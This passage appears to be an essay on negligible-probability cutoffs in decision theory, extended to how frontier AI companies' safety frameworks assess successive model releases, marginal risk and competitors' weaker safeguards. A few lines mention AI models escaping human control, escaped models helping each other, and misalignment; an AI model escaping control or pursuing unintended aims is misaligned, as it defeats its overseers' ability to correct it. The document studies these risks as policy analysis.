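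Lundgren and Stefánsson anticipate this reply and point to Lyme disease, which can have vague symptoms or none. Smith thinks that someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite who is booking a trip abroad may reasonably ignore the chance of being too ill to travel. That seems right for the trip, but the objection was about cheap precautions, and it still holds for them. If a simple test could find the disease early, the rule would permit the person to skip it even when it was well worth its cost.

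Lundgren and Stefánsson also describe a more serious case, in which a cancer depends on a condition that is abnormal but common. The rule could then treat a high probability of death as negligible. Smith might reply that a common condition needs little explanation, but this does not address the possibility, shown by the 20 supports, that an outcome can be both abnormal and probable.

It is also often unclear which outcomes need explaining. Lundgren and Stefánsson ask whether a cancer that arises from random fluctuation is like a losing lottery ticket or like a late bus, which may also be late because of random fluctuations in traffic. Whether a patient may ignore the cancer depends on the answer. They add that if people can adjust the threshold whenever it gives a bad result, the rule does little to help them decide what to ignore.

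The last objection is that the worst outcomes are sometimes the most abnormal. Radon, a radioactive gas, escapes from some building materials, usually in small amounts. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that extreme levels are both more abnormal and more dangerous, so the rule would let people ignore the levels that matter most. Smith answers this example by pointing out that a low average does not by itself mean that a high level in one building needs explaining. If the materials had passed a thorough test for radioactivity, a high level would need explaining, and ignoring it might be reasonable.

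Smith accepts that the rule can ignore extremely severe outcomes, but considers this a strength. Suppose a shopper is choosing between two grocery shops, and the route to one passes diplomatic buildings. There is a minute chance of hitting an envoy's car, derailing urgent negotiations and setting off a nuclear war. If the shopper counted this risk, it could outweigh the prices and the distance. Anyone who wants a cutoff because of Pascal's mugging will probably agree that the shopper may ignore the war. But a threshold that excludes the failure of a single well-tested support also lets the shopper ignore the collapse of a roof resting on 500 such supports, even though the collapse is over 99% likely.

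## Giving up the cutoff, or keeping it only as a rule of thumb

Someone deciding whether to live under a roof with 500 supports can avoid this mistake by counting every support's chance of failing. She combines these chances, finds that a collapse is almost certain, and lives somewhere else. We can call this proportional weighting, and it is the rule in expected utility theory that every probability, however small, counts in proportion to its size. Among rules that weight each outcome by its own probability, only this one gives the same answer however finely someone divides a harm.

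Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude in *Against the de minimis principle* that a cutoff has "no place in a normative theory of decision making", wherever we set it and whatever role it plays. They do not try to answer the arguments for cutoffs, such as the one from the St. Petersburg game. They think the faults of cutoffs are serious enough to reject them anyway, and that puzzles about infinite sequences have little practical relevance.

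The example of a ferry company shows how proportional weighting deals with splitting. Suppose the company runs 1,000 crossings a year with 200 passengers on each, and every crossing has a one-in-a-million chance of a sinking that drowns everyone aboard. New life rafts would save them all and cost £300,000 a year. The company values preventing a death at £2 million.

| Risk considered | Expected deaths | Value of preventing them | Share of the cost |
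|---|---|---|---|
| One passenger on one crossing | 0.000001 | £2 | £1.50 |
| One crossing | 0.0002 | £400 | £300 |
| One year of crossings | 0.2 | £400,000 | £300,000 |

The rafts are worth buying whether the company considers the risk of a single crossing or of a year's crossings. Dividing the sinkings by cause doesn't change this. If fires cause half of them and collisions the other half, each cause accounts for £200 a crossing. But under Buffon's cutoff, the company would count the yearly risk and ignore the risk of a single crossing.

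Expected deaths add up like this even if the sinkings are not independent. But the company must divide the cost as well as the risk, because a captain who compared the full £300,000 with the £400 at stake on one crossing would reject the rafts. When a harm can happen only once, adding separately assessed risks exaggerates the danger rather than hiding it. Two independent acts that each carry a 10% chance of human extinction carry a 19% chance together, while adding their risks gives 20%.

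### The devil's 50,000 trades

If every probability counts, a tiny chance of something enormous can outweigh everything else, as in Pascal's mugging. Beckstead and Thomas show that anyone who rejects this unwelcome implication has to accept a different one.

They imagine a dying woman to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers their probability by only a thousandth, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 trades, her ticket gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability of less than 1 in 10²¹, and she dies that night.

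There are three ways to respond:

- She can accept the last deal. A theory is reckless, which means nearly the same as fanatical, if a large enough payoff can make any long shot better than a sure thing.
- She can refuse one of the trades. A theory is timid if there are cases in which no increase in a payoff, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability, no matter how strictly we define "slight".
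- She can hold that each deal is better than the one before but that the last is not better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the principle that an option better than a second one is also better than everything the second one beats.

Every theory must be timid, be reckless or violate transitivity. If a theory is not timid, at every stage some larger payoff makes up for a slight fall in probability. A finite number of these steps can bring the probability down to any level above zero. If transitivity holds, the final long shot is better than the original certain payoff, which makes the theory reckless.

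The trades also divide a risk by act, since the devil turns an almost certain death into thousands of small losses of probability. If the woman ignored each loss because it was small, she would end up with the last deal, even if she had adopted a cutoff to avoid long shots. Someone who maximized her expected years of life would end up with it too, but she would have swapped the first ticket for the last one even if the devil had offered that swap as a single trade.

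Tail discounting is timid, so it eventually stops the trades. But if the cutoff is 1 in 10,000 and extra years never lose their value, the woman should accept 9,205 trades before she refuses one, which leaves her with about a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving the night.

### What timidity costs

People can give up cutoffs and still be timid rather than reckless. They can weight each outcome in proportion to its probability and put an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. Once the woman's ticket is worth nearly the maximum, multiplying the years by ten adds too little value to justify any further risk. Because the weights are proportional, splitting an outcome into equally good parts still changes nothing.

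An upper limit also has strange results. Suppose ten billion happy years would come very close to the limit, and a fair coin decides what happens to you. In one gamble, heads gives you ten billion happy years and tails gives you an hour of misery. In the other, heads gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years and tails gives you two hours of misery. Beckstead and Thomas point out that you should then choose the first gamble, because the extra hour of misery matters more than all the extra happy years.

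They also use a raffle to argue against timidity in general. Suppose there is a 10% chance of drawing a golden ticket, which sets off a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. A timid theory might rank this as no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives. Now suppose we improve the mechanism so that it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and otherwise saves 999. The next version has a 99% chance of saving 100,000 and otherwise saves 998. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody.

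Each change seems to be a clear improvement, since it almost certainly multiplies the lives saved by ten and at worst costs one life. If they are all improvements, the last version is better than the first, so this timid theory is wrong. The argument divides a loss of 1,000 lives into single lives without relying on ignoring any of them, because the tenfold gain has to outweigh the extra death at every step. A defender of timidity has to reject at least one of these steps or give up transitivity.

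Timid theories can also make distant events matter in odd ways. If value has an upper limit, helping a billion people out of extreme poverty could be almost worthless because things had gone very well in other galaxies. Timid people may even have to back some long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose records show an equally good past, although historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible one. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are true, while another would benefit only a few people, and only if the conspiracy happened. If the records are true, the world is already close to the upper limit, and the first policy adds almost nothing, so the second may be better.

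Recklessness has its own problems. Someone who puts no upper limit on utility values the St. Petersburg game more highly than any prize it can give. Whatever she won, she would give it back for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar game for every reckless theory. They also argue that reckless people should prefer any chance, however small, of an infinite benefit to any certain finite benefit.

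This weakens the case for cutoffs, though proportional weighting remains uncomfortable. A cutoff is only one form of timidity. It has the general drawbacks of timidity, and it adds a boundary at which a minute change in probability can matter more than any number of lives.

### Counting a risk without forbidding it

Without a cutoff, the chance that a car trip will kill somebody always counts, but the benefit of the trip can outweigh it. This answers the worry that giving up the cutoff would forbid driving. In the seat-belt study, about one trip in 3.5 million ended in a death. If we value preventing a death at $6 million, the risk on each trip is equivalent to a cost of about $1.70. A driver can take this into account and still go to the shops, although it may be enough to make fastening a seat belt worthwhile.

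Someone who believes in an absolute ban on killing cannot give this answer. A cutoff may not help them either. Adler points out in *Why De Minimis?* that a cutoff of one in a million might still forbid driving, because an ordinary driver may well have at least that chance of killing a pedestrian. He argues that people who believe in duties not to kill should let large enough benefits outweigh those duties.

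He imagines a chemical that kills people with a very rare mutation. One version also greatly improves their health while they are alive, and another gives them no benefit. A cutoff treats the two versions alike because the mutation is equally improbable. A duty that can be outweighed by benefits might permit the first version and forbid the second.

Another of Adler's examples shows how this kind of duty deals with splitting. A polluting factory process will probably cause ten more deaths a year than a cleaner one, but saves $70 million. At $6 million a death, the expected harm is $60 million. Suppose using a process that might kill people is wrong unless its expected benefits are at least ten times its expected harm. The benefits here are less than 1.2 times the harm, so using the process is wrong. If it were a hundred times safer, the benefits would be about 117 times the harm, and the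 company could use it.

Suppose the company divides the original process among 100 workshops. Each workshop has a hundredth of the expected deaths and a hundredth of the savings. The ratio stays the same, so every workshop's process is still wrong.

The ban on killing is then no longer absolute. Under the ten-to-one rule, Tarsney's alien may press a button that kills ten named people to save 10,000. People who find that unacceptable have a reason to keep looking for a cutoff that works, but people who only want driving to be permitted do not.

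### Saving the effort of thinking

A cutoff might still be a useful shortcut. Adler argues that perfectly rational officials with unlimited mental capacity would have no good reason to use one, but real officials can't consider everything. A toxicologist, for example, has time to work with only a few of the infinitely many possible curves relating a chemical's dose to its effects. Similarly, an agency can use a quick check of individual risk to decide which chemicals to analyze fully.

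Saving effort is not enough to justify a shortcut, since tossing a coin would save even more. Adler warns that ignoring many improbable outcomes can seriously distort the result if their total probability is not trivial. It is also hard to find out whether a particular cutoff is worth using, because an official would have to carry out the full analysis to compare the results, and the cutoff would then save no effort. Adler thinks some cutoffs are probably justified but that we have no good method for telling which ones.

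Legislators might also want a fixed cutoff to restrain officials who are too friendly to the companies they regulate. Adler doubts that this would work, because experts often dispute risk assessments, and checking one is much harder than checking whether a car is going 55 miles an hour. Officials would be even harder to restrain if they could also choose whether to assess a day, a district or a single chemical.

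Saving effort is no reason to divide a risk. Listing 1,001 possible faults takes longer than estimating the chance that a machine will fail, and the ferry company can find its annual risk with one multiplication. Its captains don't need to think about sinking before every crossing if somebody at head office has already calculated the risk for the year. If nobody has, the company may go without rafts that are worth £100,000 a year more than they cost.

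*Against the de minimis principle* mentions a cutoff on expected loss instead of probability. This fits the purpose better, because a risk with an expected loss of a few pence is rarely worth an hour of analysis. But people can still divide an expected loss into parts that fall below the cutoff. With a cutoff of £10, the ferry company would ignore the expected loss of £2 for each passenger on each crossing, and so would ignore the entire £400,000 a year.

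### When the evidence is strong or weak

Aven and Seif (2022) defended the cutoff as a useful principle in practice. They observed that the debate had mostly treated risk as a matter of probability, and they also considered approaches that make uncertainty and knowledge central.

The strength of the evidence for a probability might matter, as well as the probability itself. Suppose you have excellent evidence that one coin is fair, while another has either two heads or two tails and you have no idea which. You might give both a 50% chance of landing heads, but your estimate for the first coin has much stronger support. A cutoff could take this into account by letting people ignore a risk only if they have strong evidence that its probability is low. A regulator could not then ignore a new chemical just because nobody had studied it enough to find any harm.

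This restriction is sensible, but it does not prevent splitting. Parfit's engineers might know each component's failure rate very precisely after decades of testing. The restriction would still let them ignore every component, although a catastrophe would soon be likely. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) answered Aven and Seif by clarifying their own argument that cutoffs cause problems whether people apply them locally or globally. Their original article had already noted that these problems arise whatever level of certainty a cutoff is set for.

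*An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, an essay from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, takes nearly the opposite approach, arguing that we may sometimes ignore very small probabilities because our evidence about them is weak. It separates known chances, such as those of a fair roulette wheel, from guesses about what the world is like. It defends ignoring small probabilities only when they are guesses, and leaves open whether we may also ignore small known chances.

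Pascal's chance of getting his reward is a guess of this kind. Suppose the mugger promises a billion dollars, but a second mugger might offer two billion to anyone who still has a wallet. Pascal should keep his wallet if the second offer is more than half as likely to be genuine as the first. Nobody has evidence precise enough to compare two such probabilities.

The essay compares this to measuring a board with a ruler marked only in centimetres. You can tell that the board is about 10.5 cm wide, but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. If your evidence can't distinguish a probability from zero, you may be entitled to treat it as zero. Nicholas Smith similarly compares decisions to building work, where a plan for a 10.5 cm board might allow an error of 2 mm either way.

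Small errors can add up, though. If a builder lays 100 boards side by side and each is 2 mm too narrow, the floor will be 20 cm short. Rounding down many probabilities has the same effect, because every error is in the same direction.

So this defence of cutoffs should apply to the total risk, not to its parts. The essay gives the example of a driver who has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident on the way to the grocery store and divides the journey into inches. A five-mile drive has 316,800 inches, so the chance of an accident in any one inch is about 1 in 32 billion. Nobody could measure that directly, but if accident statistics give a good estimate for the whole drive, the chances for all the inches have to add up to it. Not knowing the exact risk in each inch therefore doesn't give the driver a reason to go without a seat belt.

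Sometimes the estimate of the total is poor as well. Rethink Priorities considers an asteroid that a billion missiles might stop, where the evidence for each missile shows only that its chance of success is somewhere between zero and 1 in 900 million. Anyone deciding about a single missile might round this down to zero. But if the missiles succeed or fail independently and all have the same chance, the chance that at least one succeeds could be anything from zero to about 67%, a range far too wide to treat as zero.

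The essay concedes that rounding down "seems reckless" even for someone considering a single missile. Its best answer is that people may choose any probability within the range for practical reasons, and should choose a higher one here because wasting a missile is much less serious than losing the Earth. This gives the right advice about the asteroid, but it relies on weighing the size of the harm, which the cutoff was supposed to make unnecessary.

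Rounding down is easier to defend when tiny chances point in both directions. The missile might miss, but terrorists might also steal it and knock a harmless asteroid towards the Earth. Counting only one of these possibilities could easily lead to a worse decision than ignoring both. Pascal's mugging is a good case for rounding down for the same reason, and also because Pascal has nothing like the driver's accident statistics. He has no reliable figure for muggers with magical powers from which to work out the chance that this one is honest.

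## How successive AI releases can divide a risk

AI companies release new models every few months and decide separately whether each one is safe enough. Newer models can usually do more than older ones, including helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. If a company compares each new model only with the one before it, the increase in danger may look small each time, even though the total increase since the first model is large.

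*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, had published policies for these decisions by December 2025. Most of the policies set levels of dangerous capability, not probabilities of death. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't give a probability below which the company may ignore such a harm. The policies therefore only partly resemble a cutoff like Buffon's. The resemblance is closest where a company may disregard a small increase in risk because it is small.

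### Fixed capability thresholds

A capability threshold describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI tests for this ability before release. If it finds the ability, it must add safeguards, such as blocking dangerous requests and protecting the model from theft. OpenAI also has a Critical threshold, which requires safeguards even during development.

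If each model is slightly better at biology than the last, one of them will eventually reach a fixed threshold. OpenAI's releases in 2024 and 2025 are an example. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that OpenAI found o1-preview could help experts plan for known biological threats, which the company classed as a medium risk at the time. It later found that models like deep research, without safeguards, were close to being able to help novices. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent and, in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), took the precaution of treating the model as High. OpenAI compared each model with a described level of ability, so it didn't matter how little one model improved on another.

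The same thing happened more recently in cybersecurity. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold. On September 1, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI placed at this level, and it needed stronger safeguards.

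A company can change the fixed thresholds it sets. Between the two Astra announcements, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework. Anthropic changed two of its own thresholds in 2026. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to track the threat better, and the one for automated AI research because it had "proven difficult to operationalize". These are ordinary reasons for revising a policy. But if a company raised a threshold every time a model came close to it, the threshold would protect people no better than a comparison with the previous model.

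A threshold also applies to one model at a time. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model that reaches none of the company's capability levels as an acceptable risk, however many such models came before it.

### Marginal risk and its baselines

Companies also look at marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model as possible baselines. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, partly because it is easier to estimate than total risk. Catastrophes are too rare to provide good statistics, but researchers can test whether people do better at a dangerous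 task with a model than without one.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates two types of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper finds that companies' safety policies are inconsistent about which type they use. It warns that if companies move towards post-AI baselines, each model may look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

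Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack in any year would be 1% without AI, and each of 20 releases raises it by 0.4 percentage points. Suppose also that a company approves a model only if it adds less than 0.5 points to the baseline.

| Release | Total yearly risk | Increase over the previous release | Increase over a world without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
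| 2 | 1.8% | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 3% | 0.4 points | 2 points |
| 20 | 9% | 0.4 points | 8 points |

The company would reject the second model using the pre-AI baseline but approve all 20 using the post-AI baseline, even though the yearly risk would then be nine times what it was.

The increases do add up correctly. If *R*₀ is the risk without AI and *R*ₖ is the risk after release *k*, then

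(*R*₁ − *R*₀) + (*R*₂ − *R*₁) + … + (*R*ₙ − *R*ₙ₋₁) = *R*ₙ − *R*₀,

because each total in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. A company that kept a running sum would notice the 8 points. It misses them only if it compares each increase with the limit and then starts again from zero, as a pedestrian does who considers each crossing separately.

The paper describes a danger but does not estimate how large the total risk has become. It recommends that developers state which baseline they use, publish more about the factors behind their risk estimates, and prepare to reduce the total before it becomes unacceptably high.

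A pre-AI baseline, however, can count the same risk more than once. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, and the first raised the yearly risk by 5 points while the other four added nothing. Each company would find that its model raises the risk by 5 points compared with a world without AI. These figures add up to 25 points, but the total increase is only 5, and withdrawing any one model would not reduce it.

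### Smaller steps and more developers

A company whose model fails a marginal test can pass it by splitting the change across several releases. In the example above, a single model that added 2 points would fail, but five models that each added 0.4 would pass and add the same total. This can happen without any intention to get around the test, because a company that updates its model every month instead of every year will usually make smaller changes each time.

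A limit on the rate of increase would deal with this. If a company could add no more than 0.5 points a year, twelve monthly updates would have to share those 0.5 points. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would include speed limits, though these are meant to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, not to limit marginal risk. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up.

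A rate limit for each company would still not limit the total, because the number of companies can grow. If ten companies each add 0.5 points a year, the risk rises by 5 points a year. The companies would need to share one limit, and somebody would have to divide it among them.

When the total risk is high, marginal risk can be misleading in another way. Suppose five developers each have an independent 50% chance of causing the same catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. With four developers it would be about 94%. Each developer can therefore truthfully claim that its own withdrawal would reduce the risk by only about 3 percentage points, even though this risk would fall to zero if all five withdrew. Those five reductions add up to less than 16 points, so even a careful running sum of them would miss most of the risk.

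The figures are even further apart if the developers use such similar methods that they would all fail together. One developer's withdrawal would then make no difference. Like Kosonen's asteroid operators, each developer can achieve almost nothing alone, though they can achieve a great deal together.

Williams and colleagues make a related point about legal liability. They imagine a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company could argue that the worker would have become ill even without exposure at its mine. Courts in some places would still hold every company liable.

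### Matching a competitor's weaker safeguards

Williams and colleagues mainly study clauses that let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. They found that, as of October 2025, at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed a similar weakening only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. The company broadened the clause in October 2024, and OpenAI added one in April 2025.

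To use such a clause properly, a company has to establish that the competitor's model has reached the dangerous capability, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that weakening its own would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Each of these is hard to establish. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while it was still unsure whether the model needed them, and a company knows much less about other companies' models than about its own. Competitors may also keep their safeguards secret for commercial or security reasons. A company that overestimates a competitor's model or underestimates its safeguards will weaken its own protections without good reason, and commercial pressure makes both mistakes more tempting.

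Even perfect assessments would leave two problems, according to Williams and colleagues. One is a race to the bottom, in which a single careless company sets the standard for everyone else. The other is a gradual increase in total risk. Several companies might each reduce their safeguards slightly and reasonably judge that their own contribution to the total is minor. Because each decision looks justified by itself, nobody may notice the increase. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that fails to notice its water heating up. They consider the danger plausible, particularly if no regulator is monitoring the total, but don't claim to have observed it.

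Companies in other industries do not usually argue this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it reduce its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulation does compare new systems with existing ones, but it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the current state of the art. Under this rule, adding more trains could still lead to more accidents, but one badly run railway would not entitle the others to become less safe.

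### When withholding a model prevents little

The argument for looking at marginal risk is strongest for misuse. Suppose a terrorist wants help with a biological weapon, and anyone can already download an equally capable model with no safeguards. If another company's model blocks the request, the terrorist can use the downloadable one, so the company has paid for a safeguard that protects nobody. Such safeguards can be expensive. Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

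Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused to improve safety while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. A company that looked only at the danger of its own model would miss this effect. Amodei similarly argues that a leading company can raise standards across the industry. These arguments are a reason to consider what happens when a company holds back, but they are difficult to test, and a company that profits from its models has an interest in believing them.

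Williams and colleagues set out the conditions under which weakening a safeguard would leave the risk of misuse unchanged, assuming equally capable models:

- People who want to do harm already know about the competitor's dangerous model.
- They can switch to it without much trouble.
- They gain nothing from using the two models together.

They consider the first two questionable and the last one unlikely. A terrorist may know only the most famous models, or may lack the equipment to run a model that anyone can download. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful together than either alone. So even when an equivalent exists, weakening the safeguards on a well-known model can increase the danger.

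The argument is weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, the harm depends on how many people use it, and a second chatbot with the same fault may reach people who never used the first. Williams and colleagues also give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control. A second such model could roughly double the chance. The total is 1.99% if the two risks are independent, and it could be higher if escaped models helped each other.

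### When a company has to assess a model again

Full safety assessments take time, so companies do not repeat them for every minor update. This is another way small changes can build up. Suppose a company reassesses a model only when its score on a test of dangerous skills has risen by more than 10 points, and each update adds 4. The company will never reassess if it compares each update with the previous one. If it instead compares each update with the last version it fully assessed, the third will trigger a reassessment because the score will have risen by 12.

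Google's framework uses the second method. The company checks later versions of a model for new capabilities or material improvements since the last fully assessed version. It then considers whether the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Several small improvements therefore count together, provided the company's quicker tests detect them.

Under the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, small increases in computing resources add up across updates, but other small changes might not. Meta publishes a new report when it trains a model from scratch. An update also triggers a report if it crosses a risk threshold, includes significant changes that materially increase dangerous capabilities, or brings total computing resources substantially above the total used for the last version with a published report. But Meta presumes that a model keeps its old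 risk rating after a "non-material" modification, even one that increases dangerous capabilities. The framework does not specify how to treat a long series of such modifications. Meta must update a report if a change in circumstances materially alters its previous assessment, which could catch such a series if somebody adds up the modifications.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks existing safeguards do not address. Because the model is compared with the threshold rather than with its predecessor, many small updates cannot avoid an assessment just because each is close to the last. The framework's examples are less strict, since they include incremental updates only if these bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A hurried reader might therefore overlook a series of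 modest, expected increases. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on complying with Californian and European law, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

Anthropic's risk reporting depends less on changes to individual models. Every three to six months, it publishes a risk report that covers all its publicly available models and some internal ones, whether or not any single release was important. It must also publish an extra analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. A series of small improvements might never trigger the extra analysis, but the next regular report would still cover them.

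A report that covers several models together can still rely on comparisons with earlier ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues in part that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the models it covers. (Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) Experience with similar models is good evidence, but it becomes weaker as new models grow less like the old ones. The report lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

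### Which baseline each framework uses

The four frameworks generally use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous. They differ in how much other companies' models can affect what happens after that decision.

| Framework | Baseline for dangerous capabilities | How other developers' models count |
|---|---|---|
| Google | A world without generative AI, for misuse | They can be a reason to accept a misuse risk |
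| Meta | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | They provide a reference class and evidence about remaining risk |
| OpenAI | Tools available in 2021, for biology and chemistry | They are part of the baseline risk and can justify weaker safeguards |
| Anthropic | For example, the best AI models of 2023, for novel weapons | They can help justify going ahead, with extra approval |

Google's framework allows a fixed baseline for deciding whether a model has reached a dangerous level and a rising one for deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. The company might decide that a model has reached a dangerous level because it gives much more help than people could get without generative AI. When it then judges the remaining risk, it may consider that other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards, so its own release would probably add little. For risks from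 automated AI research and misalignment, the framework does not list other companies' models among the factors for judging deployment safeguards. This fits Williams and colleagues' view that the marginal argument is weaker for loss of control.

OpenAI can weaken its safeguards in response to another developer only after rigorously confirming that the developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Two companies that both followed this last condition could not keep undercutting each other. But both could keep weakening their safeguards in response to a third company, as long as they stayed slightly stronger than that company's each time.

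The word "meaningfully" makes this clause similar to a negligibility cutoff, but the clause gives no number. Ten adjustments could together meaningfully increase the risk even if none of them did so alone. Because the clause refers to the overall risk, OpenAI could prevent this by comparing the risk after each adjustment with the risk before the first one, but the clause does not specify that starting point.

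Meta's first framework had a different problem. According to Williams and colleagues, a model reached its critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies had equally dangerous models, neither would meet that test, because people could use the other one instead. The new version mostly asks whether a model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, which can be true of both. Part of its definition of a critical risk still uses the older idea.

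Anthropic's rules now require it to publish what it knows about its competitors, and how the comparison affected its decision, if it considers the total risk from the industry's AI systems high and relies partly on a marginal argument to go ahead. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. These rules make the total risk harder to overlook, but they do not set a maximum for it.

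Other developers can also raise Anthropic's standards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case for those models' safety, it promises to match or exceed their precautions and to delay its own models until it can. But it no longer commits to meeting its industry-wide recommendations regardless of what others do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

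The choice of baseline also matters for the speed of AI research. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. If the company compared each year with the year before, progress could accelerate by 20% a year indefinitely without ever registering as a doubling. Anthropic instead compares progress with the rates expected and observed without significant help from AI, so the rate would double after four such years, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. However, if AI sped up research while other sources of progress slowed, the overall rate might not change. Anthropic would not then consider the threshold crossed, even if progress was much faster than it would have been without AI.

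### The EU Code and California's SB 53

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, also relies on levels. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers who sign it must define measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. Williams and colleagues find the rules on competitors less clear. The Code appears to let a company compare its model with openly available ones when deciding how well to protect its own from theft, but it is uncertain whether the company may use the same comparison for other safeguards.

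Under the Code, a developer can avoid some requirements, such as outside evaluation, if its model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The new model's scores on relevant tests must also be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error. These margins could build up if each lightly tested model served as the reference for the next, but not if developers always compare new models with one that has had a full assessment.

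California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish how they identify models whose capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If a model contributed to a hundred separate incidents with 40 deaths each, 4,000 people would die, but none of the incidents would be large enough to meet the definition. The law also excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from public sources, but AI models of this general kind do not count as such sources. A company therefore cannot use this exclusion just because a competitor's chatbot already gives the same answer.

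OpenAI and Meta also leave some gradual harms out of their frameworks, which cover mainly outcomes whose damage is immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms may unfold gradually, but leaves those to other safety processes.

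## Testing the repairs on a sequence of AI releases

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly describe capabilities, so we cannot apply a probability cutoff to them directly. We can compare the repairs using an invented example. Suppose five developers each release two AI models a year for ten years, which makes 20 releases each and 100 in total. Each release has an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that kills a million people. Each release also brings benefits, such as better medicine, worth as much as saving 30 lives. Everyone uses Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

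| Releases considered | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Expected deaths | Benefits, in lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One release | 1 in 20,000 | 50 | 30 |
| One developer's releases in a year | Just under 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 60 |
| One developer's 20 releases | About 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 |
| All 100 releases | About 1 in 200 | 5,000 | 3,000 |

Developers who apply naive discounting to one release at a time will approve all 100. Each release seems to save 30 lives when its small risk is ignored, but on average it causes 20 more deaths than it prevents. Assessing a developer's releases a year at a time doesn't help, because the combined risk from its two releases is about 0.99998 in 10,000, just below the cutoff.

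### When releases share a cause

A shared cause could make the total much lower than 1 in 200. Suppose every developer uses the same training method, which has a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing a fatal flaw. Suppose also that if the method is flawed, any release will set off the same catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is then 1 in 20,000 whether the developers make one release or 100, so the first release accounts for all 50 expected deaths.

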